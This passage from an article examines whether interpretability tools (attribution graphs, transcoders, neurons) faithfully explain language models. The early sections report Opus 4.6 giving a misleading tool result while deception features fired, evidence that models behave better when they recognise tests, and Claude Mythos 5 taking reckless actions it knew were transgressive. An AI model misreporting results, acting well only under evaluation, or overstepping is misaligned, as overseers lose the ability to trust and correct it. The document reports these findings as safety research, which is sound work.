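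The attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. Opus 4.6 had worked out the correct answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, one path carried a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output, and another carried a feature for "ends in 91" from the earlier calculation. The second path had more influence, so the model reported the number ending in 91.

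The graph showed where the 491 came from, whereas the list of active features had only raised the suspicion of deception. But the graph didn't account for the deception features that were active on tokens after the model's answer. Researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words, and its descriptions of those later tokens mentioned deception. Anthropic concluded that the substitution wasn't deliberate, but that the model then recognized its report as misleading. The card describes no intervention on the two paths, so by the standard of the Haiku studies this explanation is still a hypothesis.

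These graphs also used a weakly causal crosscoder, a different kind of dictionary, instead of the cross-layer transcoder. The example therefore supports attribution graphs in general more than it supports the specific replacement model Anthropic built for Haiku.

Most of the remaining interpretability work on Opus 4.6 used other tools. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who mentioned drinking vodka at 3 a.m. An activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia both indicated that the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker well before it replied. Researchers also used autoencoder features to flag training transcripts for signs of deception or distress, and to compare versions of the model from different points in training. The same kind of comparison had earlier shown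 a sharp rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's features for being under evaluation.

Researchers used steering vectors to check whether Opus 4.6 behaved well only because it recognized tests. They recorded its activations on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and used the difference between the activations as a direction for recognizing tests. Suppressing one such direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful requests.

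The autoencoder results depend on a sparse dictionary, so they support the modest claim that researchers can extract readable units from a production model. Steering vectors and activation oracles produced some of the card's most important safety evidence without a dictionary, by working directly on activations that still contain superposition.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. Anthropic didn't name the tools in its summary of the findings, so the summary isn't evidence that attribution graphs are being used more widely.

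Graphs played a small part in the Opus 4.6 assessment, perhaps for practical reasons. One behavioural audit covered about 2,400 transcripts. At one or two hours per graph, reading one graph per transcript would take 2,400 to 4,800 hours, and each graph would explain only one token of the output. Researchers can use autoencoder features to screen transcripts automatically and keep graphs for the few cases where they need to know what produced a particular answer.

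## Whether the replacement computes the way the original does

In the Haiku case studies, researchers changed features inside the model and usually got the kind of output they expected from the graphs. The second premise is the broader claim that the features in a graph, and the links between them, are the ones the original model uses. Researchers call this property mechanistic faithfulness.

### How two models can agree and still differ

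Suppose a model's first layer computes B whenever the input contains A, and its second layer reads B and adds 2 to the output. A cross-layer transcoder could learn one feature for each step. But it could also learn a single feature that reads A, writes B into the first layer's output, and adds 2 directly to the second layer's output.

| Situation | A | B | Original's output | Replacement's output |
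|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input with A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary input without A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A present, B removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A absent, B added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs the two models agree exactly. The replacement has no reconstruction error, so its graphs would get a perfect replacement score. The models differ visibly only when someone changes B without changing A, which never happens in the training data.

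Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Nothing in that training discourages the shortcut, and sparsity favors it because it activates one feature instead of two. They write that even a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original's, and might then make large errors on unusual inputs.

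Researchers hope that requiring the transcoder to match every layer's output, and not just the final answer, limits how far its computation can differ from the original's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues by analogy that two sorting programs are probably running the same algorithm if they must have the same contents in memory after every step. Cross-layer features weaken this protection because they let a replacement have the right values at two layers without computing the second from the first.

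### Changing features inside the original

Ameisen and colleagues call their standard intervention constrained patching. They run the original model on a prompt and record its MLP outputs. Then they choose the features to change, their new strengths, and a range of layers. Within that range, they replace each chosen feature's usual contribution to the MLP outputs with the new one and hold the results fixed. Later layers run normally, except that the attention patterns stay as they were in the original run.

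Holding the outputs fixed avoids counting an effect twice. A cross-layer feature might write to layers 2 and 3 because, in the original model, layer 2's output causes layer 3's. If researchers changed layer 2, let layer 3 respond, and also added the feature's change at layer 3, they would apply the same effect twice.

The test is partly independent of the transcoder because researchers observe the effects in the original model. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a replacement that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear.

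Some of the predicted effects, however, can hardly fail to appear. Suppose that in a graph, feature P excites Q, Q excites R, and R promotes a token. If researchers suppress P in every layer up to the one where Q reads, Q's input has to fall, because with attention frozen, only linear steps connect the two. Ameisen and colleagues say that this effect comes "for free". The responses of R and the token are the real test, because they depend on how the original model's MLP layers react.

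The end of the range also matters. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act on "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range extends past those layers, it fixes the outputs that would carry the effect, and the intervention seems to do little. The researchers therefore tried different end layers and used the one with the largest effect on the output. They had a good reason to avoid ranges that block the effect, but choosing the maximum makes the results look better than they would with a layer chosen in advance.

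The changes usually have to be oversized too. Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the output, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they inject a feature that wasn't active, they often make it much stronger than usual. One supernode in the acronym graph promotes the "A" in "DAG". Setting it to −1 times its normal value had a minor effect on the answer, and the researchers had to set it to −5 times that value to see a clear effect.

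Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible here, since the supernode for "A" contained one feature and the one for "D" contained six. But an effect that appears only at −5 shows that a feature can influence the output without showing how much it normally does.

A test of a later effect can succeed without revealing a shortcut. In the example with A and B, suppose researchers suppress the shortcut feature in the original model's first layer. B disappears, the second layer no longer detects it, and the output falls from 2 to 0. The replacement's graph predicts the same fall but attributes it to a direct link from A. Researchers would have to change B alone to expose the mistake, but the dictionary has no feature for B alone.

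### Testing many features at once

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests, using the 18-layer research model. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

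In a similar test on the model's output, a feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of removing that feature better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. The longer paths in a graph therefore contain real information.

The 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs are broadly right about which features matter to which, but the test was lenient. It compared how the effects ranked, not how large they were. It also ignored their sign, so a pair could count as agreement even if the graph showed one feature exciting another that it actually suppressed. Each change also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so the effect on nearby features was partly automatic.

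A stricter test compares the whole internal state of the two models. The researchers perturbed the original and the local replacement model in the same way, with attention frozen in both, and measured how each model's activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

These two figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart, and the squared distance between them is 0.4 times their squared length. So one layer after a change, the replacement's response is typically about the right size but noticeably off in direction. For the largest dictionary, the cosine similarity at this point ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across different kinds of change.

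The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the response gets worse gradually, and the researchers saw signs that it was slightly worse for larger dictionaries. The size of the response can become catastrophically wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect that frozen normalization causes the error in size, because the local replacement model no longer scales down a vector that has grown. If they are right, much of this error comes from a simplification in the method rather than from bad features, but the error in direction would still need another explanation.

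Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but in these tests they didn't respond to changes more accurately. This is some evidence that scaling won't solve the remaining problems. Haiku's dictionary is larger still but reconstructs its model less accurately, so there is no reason to expect it to be more faithful.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies, and they suspect a combination of causes. Elsewhere, they describe the case-study tests as very coarse. Researchers typically change a whole supernode at once, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use the layer that gives the largest effect. Mistakes about single features can then cancel out. If a graph predicts that three features contribute 3, 1 and 1 to a target, and they actually contribute 1, 2 and 2, every prediction is wrong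 but the total is still 5.

The second premise therefore holds up best for groups of features and for effects within a few layers. That is enough to support a claim such as "Haiku represents Texas on the way to Austin", but not to trust what a graph implies about one feature's effect on another many layers later. Safety researchers would need predictions that precise to be sure how a model would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

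### Shorter paths and missing steps

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter and easier to read partly by leaving steps out. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this interaction, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

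#### A network with known steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a small network whose steps they knew, because nobody knows the true steps in a language model. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and should answer "true" when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The first layer has four neurons that detect differences. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. Another covers the opposite case, and the other two do the same for c and d. The second layer's single neuron adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

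The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The original network cannot produce the answer without the second layer's neuron. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn a feature for the second layer's step.

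The sparsity penalty helps explain the result. It depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature with a decoder vector of length 1 for a single layer has a combined length of 1, while a feature with such vectors for four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, rather than 4. The tanh function further reduces the penalty for writing to extra layers. Doubling the decoder length of a strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty sum, whereas activating a second strong feature adds nearly 1.

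A lookup table for 16 inputs is small, but in a language model many different inputs can lead to the same intermediate concept, and a shortcut that skips the concept needs a feature for each input. Dallas, Houston and San Antonio could all activate one Texas feature, but without it each city would need its own link to Austin. A limited dictionary doesn't have enough features to do this everywhere. Shortcuts are most likely where the inputs are common and the dictionary is large, which might be one reason larger dictionaries seem slightly less faithful.

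#### Signs of the same problem in language models

The paper's abstract calls the evidence from real models preliminary. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers throughout. Zhuo and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their transcoder averaged 10 active features per layer, with 13.8 in the third layer, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last. They say this is consistent with the finding that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty.

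If a model computes something early and then only amplifies it, a good cross-layer transcoder should have many early features and few late ones, because cross-layer features are meant to remove that kind of repetition. We would expect the same pattern from a transcoder that takes shortcuts, so an uneven spread of features across layers doesn't prove that a transcoder has skipped any steps.

Lange and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using per-layer and cross-layer graphs of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph contained features for forms of "sell" and more general features for lists of present-tense verbs. When they suppressed the verb-list features, the model's answer changed to "selling". This had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, so the features were not specific to the memorized text. They found no counterpart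 to the verb-list features in the cross-layer graph, where paths ran mostly from the first layers straight to the output.

The per-layer graph suggests that the model applies general grammar even to text it has memorized, while the cross-layer graph suggests that it looks the sentence up. The interventions favour the per-layer account, because changing the verb-list features changed the answer in the original model. But the two dictionaries came from different training runs, and the cross-layer dictionary may lack a feature that another run would have learned. Lange and colleagues also say they can't rule out the opposite error, in which the per-layer transcoder adds intermediate steps that the original model doesn't take.

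The broader perturbation tests don't show a clear advantage for per-layer transcoders either. Ameisen and colleagues found that they predicted the direction of a response about as well as cross-layer transcoders did. The per-layer version had a smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries its errors then grew slightly faster. They suggest that shorter paths give errors fewer chances to accumulate. So cross-layer features risk hiding intermediate steps, but they aren't less faithful in every respect. Someone who wants to know whether a model went through a particular step should also check a per-layer graph.

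### A feature for one memorized input

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful in a different way. Olah shows this with another toy example, in a note he describes as very preliminary. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learns the same solution.

Olah then added repeated copies of one list to the training data. The list had 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When the copies made up about 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a single feature that recognized the list and produced the whole answer. One active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, so training favors memorizing the list, even though the original layer treats it like any other.

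Small changes to the input reveal the difference. Suppose the memorizing feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. For the input (1, 1, 1), it gives the right answer, (1, 1, 1). If the first number rises to 1.1, the original layer gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because each of its three outputs depends on all three inputs.

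A transcoder feature for a memorized text may reflect memorization by the original model or only by the transcoder. Language models do memorize some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should have features for it. But the transcoder may have memorized a passage by itself because the passage was common in its own training text. The absence of reconstruction error can't show which happened, since we would expect it in either case.

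Olah writes that he had underappreciated how much changed when the field moved from autoencoders, which describe what a layer contains, to transcoders, which are meant to show how the layer works. A clumsy description of a layer's contents can still be true, but an account of its mechanism can be false even if every feature is easy to interpret.

### Training for faithfulness

If the usual training objective permits shortcuts, researchers could change it. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors layer by layer, so that writing to four layers would count as 4 instead of 2. They hadn't tested this when they proposed it. One researcher who tried it while training transcoders for Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active features were spread across the layers. This may be because the tanh function is almost flat for strongly active features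 under either calculation. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

A shortcut can improve both reconstruction and replacement scores, so better scores don't show that a new training method has made the replacement compute more like the original. Zhuo and colleagues' way of dividing active features among layers improved both kinds of score, but they didn't test how their transcoder responds to changes.

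Olah proposes training on the responses themselves. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the absolute-value layer at (1, 1, 1), the part for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorizing feature has 1s everywhere. Comparing full Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a large layer, so his method nudges the input in a random direction v and penalizes the difference between the two responses,

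‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖².

This is equivalent to comparing the full tables when averaged over many random directions. In the toy example, the extra penalty removed the memorizing feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah also notes that a transcoder could get around the penalty by adding barely active features with large weights, which would change its Jacobian without adding much to its output.

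A sparse transcoder can only partly match the Jacobian of the MLP layer it replaces. If 50 features are active, the transcoder's response to a small change in its input can vary in at most 50 independent directions, while the real layer's response can vary in many more. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tried to get around this limit with a different kind of replacement layer. Each active unit multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, so the direction it writes in depends on the input.

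In the 18-layer model, the new layers' Jacobians matched the original's substantially better than those of transcoders with the same number of active units. The match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew but stayed more stable for the new layers. The worsening for transcoders agrees with the slight decline that Ameisen and colleagues saw in their perturbation tests, although both results come from the same model and company.

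The new layers could also change how we read the addition study. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues say that features such as the one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 are accurate in a sense but miss important structure. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation could handle many sums. If so, the transcoder has broken a single operation into a large table of special cases. The interventions on Haiku would still have worked, because each entry gives the right result for its own sums.

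Using matrices makes the graphs more unwieldy and harder to read. Matrices have no fixed output direction, so researchers have to find another way to draw the edges. Some of the matrices also did things that were hard to interpret or seemed redundant. A smaller change is to keep transcoders and tie their features more closely to the original model's parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that only features closely resembling single neurons match the MLP's Jacobian, and that a change to training can turn the remaining features into sparse combinations of neurons with little loss in reconstruction quality.

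Superposition makes it harder for researchers who train for faithfulness to decide how closely a replacement should match the original layer's Jacobian, which describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over 10 neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the other things. He considers the small components a by-product of superposition that a readable replacement needn't copy. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce this interference along with the mechanism.

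## Whether neurons would have served as well

The third premise is that replacement models succeeded because they undid superposition. Researchers can test this by tracing the same behaviours with a model's own neurons and comparing the results.

### Thresholded neurons in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders on their 18-layer model. They set every neuron below a threshold to zero and treated the remaining neurons as features. They tried a range of thresholds, since a higher one leaves fewer neurons to read but discards more of each layer's output. Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave substantially better trade-offs than the neurons did at any threshold.

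The same tests showed that neurons become easier to interpret as they activate more strongly. With a high enough activation threshold, they scored about as well for interpretability as the features in the smallest dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues expected attribution graphs built from raw neurons to still yield plenty of insights.

An activation threshold is a crude way to choose neurons because it ignores how much each neuron affects the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 and adds 0.1 to the output per unit, while another has an activation of 0.5 and adds 4 per unit. The first contributes 0.3 and the second 2, but a threshold of 1 keeps only the first. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the 2025 study left out the simplest comparison, which would have kept the tracing method and replaced the features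 with unthresholded neurons.

Benchmarks designed for dictionaries had already pointed to a smaller gap. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran a standard set of tests on neurons from five models. The neurons scored in a similar range to sparse autoencoders on all eight measures. But some of these tests are too easy to settle the question. One measures how well a simple classifier can detect a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the classifier scored 0.85 with transcoder features, 0.83 with neurons, and 0.80 with neurons from a model with random weights.

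### Two changes that closed the gap

Arora and colleagues identified two choices in earlier circuit-tracing work that had put neurons at a disadvantage. One was about which numbers to count as neurons. Most current models use gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's activation is

h = SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are two weighted sums of the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The layer then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds up the results, a step called the down-projection.

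Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. If a neuron's output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), its firing changes all four coordinates, so a circuit made of coordinates needs four nodes to describe one neuron's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to be meaningful, but no such pressure applies to the output coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection instead, their circuits became about 100 times smaller.

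The other change was in how a neuron's importance is scored. One score that takes little compute multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. In a deep network with many nonlinearities, this score can poorly predict what would happen if the neuron were missing. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between a baseline and the real activation. Arora and colleagues used 10 points, each requiring its own backward pass, and cite evidence that the method is noisy in deep models.

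They replaced it with relevance patching, or RelP, which needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari (2025), in *RelP*, presented the method, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. It changes the rules for calculating gradients:

- Attention patterns and normalization factors count as constants, as they do in attribution graphs.
- SiLU(g) equals g × σ(g), where σ(g) lies between 0 and 1, and RelP treats σ(g) as a constant too.
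- Where the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, RelP halves the gradient.

The halving prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, the ordinary gradient method gives each number credit for 6, a total of 12. RelP halves each credit to 3, so the total matches the neuron's output of 6.

Rezaei Jafari compared the scores with the effects of changing parts of GPT-2 Large, on a task where the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something. For MLP outputs, scores from ordinary gradients correlated at 0.006 with the measured effects, and RelP's scores at 0.956.

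### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested both changes on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per task, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and set all other neurons to their average values. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

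faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none).

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, and m_none is the value of m when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4.0 for the full model and 3.8 for the circuit, and m_none is 0, the faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1. Setting those 200 to their averages, and leaving the rest alone, removed nearly all of the preference. The neuron circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, even though the researchers let the autoencoder circuits include error nodes.

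This is a strong result for neurons, but the test was easy. Setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders, not with the transcoders that Anthropic used.

The links between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness above 80%, so a small set of neurons doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. Pruned transcoder graphs can have the same problem, with tens of thousands of edges.

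### Dallas and Austin in Llama

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas study on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method found 257 neurons with substantial influence on the answer. They picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted them into six groups. The groups matched the main steps found in Haiku: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

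The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 questions about different cities, changing a single neuron for saying a capital switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

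The researchers chose the multiplier for each group, and the 23 neurons are the ones whose descriptions made sense, so the study is open to some of the same selection effects as the work on Haiku. Still, it reproduces one of the best-known replacement-model results in a different model, without using a dictionary.

However, the neurons' descriptions don't suggest that each neuron represents one concept. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The model seems to represent Dallas and Austin by combining neurons with broader or different meanings, and researchers recover each concept by grouping those neurons. Researchers also merge transcoder features into supernodes, so with either method, whoever reads the graph has to do part of the work of separating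 concepts.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates that work. It groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and push the same outputs up or down, and a language model then describes each group. On the state-capitals questions, the automatic descriptions predicted which input tokens mattered about as well as human-written ones (an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.78) and were better at predicting effects on the output (0.81, against 0.65).

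### Transcoder features that match neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski asked what transcoders provide that the neurons don't already. Piotrowski works at Anthropic and helped build circuit-tracer, so the challenge comes from within the group that developed these methods.

The researchers began by repeating the 2025 baseline on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons at each layer. This did badly, as before. But when they trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output, the model's predictions came closer to the original's than they did with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs much more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct apparently has little effect on predictions. The comparison favours neurons, though, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's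 predictions, while transcoders are ordinarily trained only to match each layer's output.

#### What counts as a match

A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two cases respond to different inputs. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g × u. The input direction that raises this product fastest is

u × (gate direction) + g × (up direction),

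where the gate and up directions are the weights that produce g and u. If g and u are both 3, this is 3 × (up + gate). If g is 3 and u is −3, it is 3 × (up − gate). These directions are nearly perpendicular, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Some apparent polysemanticity may disappear at this step, before anyone trains a dictionary.

They define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same unit, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Most of the transcoders they examined had a distinct cluster of features above the cutoff.

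#### How common they are

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These are the results for the sparser transcoders in the Gemma 3 family, about two-thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Their share of all feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
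| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The shares are smaller when the cutoff is 0.7 and the average covers only the second half of each model's layers. Neuron features then account for 14% to 59% of activity, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

Ye and colleagues had found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons, and suggested that some of these features might not exist in the model itself. The two findings are compatible because neuron features, though a minority of the dictionary, are active on average more than ten times as often as the rest.

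They are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least about 40% of the nodes for every transcoder in this test. In the first third, they made up at most 33%, and their share generally fell as the researchers pruned the graphs more heavily.

#### Which features respond as the MLP does

Shabalin and Piotrowski next compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which show how each responds to small changes in its input. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the Jacobians are proportional. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. In the later layers of three Gemma models, an equal number of pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

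Nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP, by this measure, came from features that copy neurons. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the other features don't describe the layer's own computation. But Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes, not the larger interventions that researchers use to check attribution graphs. A feature that poorly predicts the effects of small changes could still represent a concept that matters when researchers switch the feature off.

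### Features that come back with a new random seed

If a transcoder's features belong to the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random initialization should learn them too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 to those of a single feature in the other run. They tested TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, and JumpReLU transcoders, which use thresholds, as Anthropic's do.

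| Type | Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when each sign counts separately. A TopK dictionary of a million features contained only about as many recurring features as the layer had units. Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added just 1,600 recurring features, which suggests that larger dictionaries may not keep finding new concepts.

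However, the similarity between 22,000 and 20,480 is partly a coincidence, because only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features were neuron features. The rest matched something else or narrowly missed matching a neuron. The JumpReLU transcoder is a bigger problem for the claim that only neurons are stable. At least 54,000 of its recurring features were not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. Anthropic's dictionaries also use JumpReLU, so the TopK results may understate how many stable features those dictionaries contain.

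The researchers found a similar difference when they compared trained features with their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder, features that didn't match neurons had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, so many of them had changed only partly during training. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were ever active had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched neurons.

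A feature that fails to recur may still describe something real. For example, if a second run learns the toy model's triangle of three arrows rotated by 60 degrees, each arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the first run. That is a similarity of 0.5, too low for any of the arrows to count as recurring, even though both runs have found the same plane.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in 96 sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. The features that almost never recurred across runs tended to lie in a region of the activation space that other runs also recovered. But removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Many of these unstable features responded to word fragments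 or punctuation.

Matching weights is a strict test. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to copy one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same design and number of neurons, and only 72.6% of the original's neurons had a close match in the copy. Since even a network of identical design missed more than a quarter of the true units, a transcoder's failure to reproduce a feature doesn't prove that the feature is false.

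### Addition and line breaks

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked two behaviours that other researchers had explained. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work had traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the part of the output that these neurons use, and removing those features similarly reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

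Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched one of the 28 neurons in their output direction. Removing only those 63 reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as products of incomplete training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone. The transcoder probably reproduces the neurons' function through both close copies and weaker, overlapping features.

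The other check concerned features that track the model's position in a line of text, which help it predict where the line will break. Anthropic researchers had found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest examples responded to nearly the same positions as a single neuron. With a looser filter across all layers, only 27 of 142 candidates were neuron features, though many of the 142 had no sharp peak at any position.

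In both cases, someone working with neurons would have found the main mechanism. Neuron graphs can also lead to new findings. Gemma 3 27B often sounds upset when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron graph to find 41 neurons linked to these expressions of distress. Reversing and amplifying those neurons' outputs cut the share of conversations with marked distress from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change.

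### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoders most clearly outperform neurons at detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs and, for each one, picked the neuron and the transcoder feature from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each of them contained the pair. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons.

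The size of the advantage depends heavily on the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder feature passed this check 21.7% of the time and another only 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

The neurons carry the information, but individual neurons are not dedicated to individual pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also scored how well each method distinguished texts with a pair from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged 0.891 and the best transcoder feature 0.988. A combination of eight neurons reached 0.991. We would expect this pattern if the pairs were in superposition, with each one spread over several neurons that also respond to other things.

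Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are only moderately active. In one test, a language model saw ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to decide which unit a new text activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range.

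A graph for translating the Russian word "красное", which means "red", shows how a transcoder can help. Three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were active on the word:

- one that responds to "red" but also to "transparent"
- one that responds to colours in general
- one that responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted", "teddy" and "red".

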